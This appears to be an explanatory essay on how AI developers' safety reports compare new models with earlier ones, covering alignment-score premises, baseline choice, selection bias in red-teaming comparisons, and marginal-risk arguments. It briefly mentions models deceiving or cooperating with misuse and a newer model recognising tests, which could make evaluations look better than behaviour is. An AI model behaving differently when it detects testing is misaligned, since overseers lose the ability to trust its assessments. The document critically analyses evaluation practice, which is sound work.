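The companies' safety reports for their 2026 models contain many comparisons with earlier releases. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". It added that Fable 5's level would be similar because the two are the same underlying model. An argument for approving Fable 5 based on these comparisons alone would need five premises.

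1. Opus 4.8's level of misaligned behaviour was acceptable.
2. The automated assessment covers the kinds of misbehaviour that matter and works equally well on both models.
3. Mythos 5's measured level is similar to Opus 4.8's.
4. The same level does no more harm in Mythos 5, although its abilities differ.
5. Fable 5's extra safeguards don't make its behaviour worse than Mythos 5's.

Anthropic measured the third premise, and the fifth is plausible because the two products share their weights. The second is harder to defend if the newer model is better at recognising tests. The alignment score can't establish the fourth, because a more capable model can do more harm at the same rate of misbehaviour.

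Anthropic called the level low as well as similar, and its system card describes many other tests, so its case didn't depend on this argument. But a reader who remembers only that Fable 5 is "similar to Opus 4.8" has accepted all five of the argument's premises.

The next release shows why an absolute rating is useful. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Comparing answers between versions might not have led to this change, because the new information was about how reliable the earlier assessments were.

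Because of a clerical error, the executive summary of the Mythos 5 card originally gave the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June 2026 to match the rest of the document. Anyone who compared the new card with an uncorrected copy of the old summary would have seen "low" in both and could have missed the change.

The choice of baseline also affects how large an improvement sounds. Anthropic reported that the 5.1 models "meet or exceed" Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests, which suggests a modest update. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests in the card, which makes the same model sound like a large jump. Anthropic also said that the model's cyber abilities were the strongest of any it had released.

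OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra likewise compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests from real use and from red-teaming. It called the result a Pareto improvement, which here means that Astra was better than Sol both at handling unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

Such comparisons can mislead when developers test the new model on requests chosen because the old model handled them badly. Suppose both models fail on a certain kind of request half of the time, and the developer keeps only the cases where the old one failed. The new model will handle half of those well and look much safer, although nothing has improved. Running the old model on the same requests again removes this effect.

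Astra was safer than its predecessor in these tests but more dangerous in another respect. OpenAI's system card (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. This level is a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on what a model's predecessor could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to offer the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first. A report that Astra refuses harmful requests more reliably than Sol would not have shown that this restriction was necessary.

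OpenAI also had to update the card after the release. On 22 September 2026, it noted that it had changed some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, a comparison between Astra and a later model could have confused differences between the models with changes in the tests. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents need their own tests because they can meet situations that a chatbot never does.

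### Marginal risk

Instead of comparing a new model with its predecessor, a company can compare the world with the model to the world without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already available:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk without it

The European Commission's Code applies this reasoning to security. Signatories normally have to protect their models' weights against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free, so money spent on guarding it would usually do more good elsewhere.

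The objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and each new open model raises the number by 10 per cent. After ten releases the total is

100 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 259

Each reviewer saw a 10 per cent rise and may have found it tolerable, but the number of attacks has more than doubled. Open models are also hard to withdraw because people keep their downloaded copies, so the baseline rises more easily than it falls.

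Companies can also use one another's models as the baseline. Suppose three companies offer models that give equally good help with a cyberattack. Each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, because attackers would switch to another. By this measure, each model's marginal risk is near zero, although the three together cause all of the added harm.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If one company is deciding alone whether to withhold a model, it should know whether doing so would prevent any attacks. But for a regulator that can set rules for all three companies, the relevant baseline is a world in which none of them offers the help.

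OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a limited version of the argument. It says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

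These conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, but they don't rule it out. If two companies had the same policy, each could respond to the other's latest adjustment with a small one of its own and judge that it added little risk. To prevent this, they would have to measure the overall risk from a fixed date before the first adjustment.
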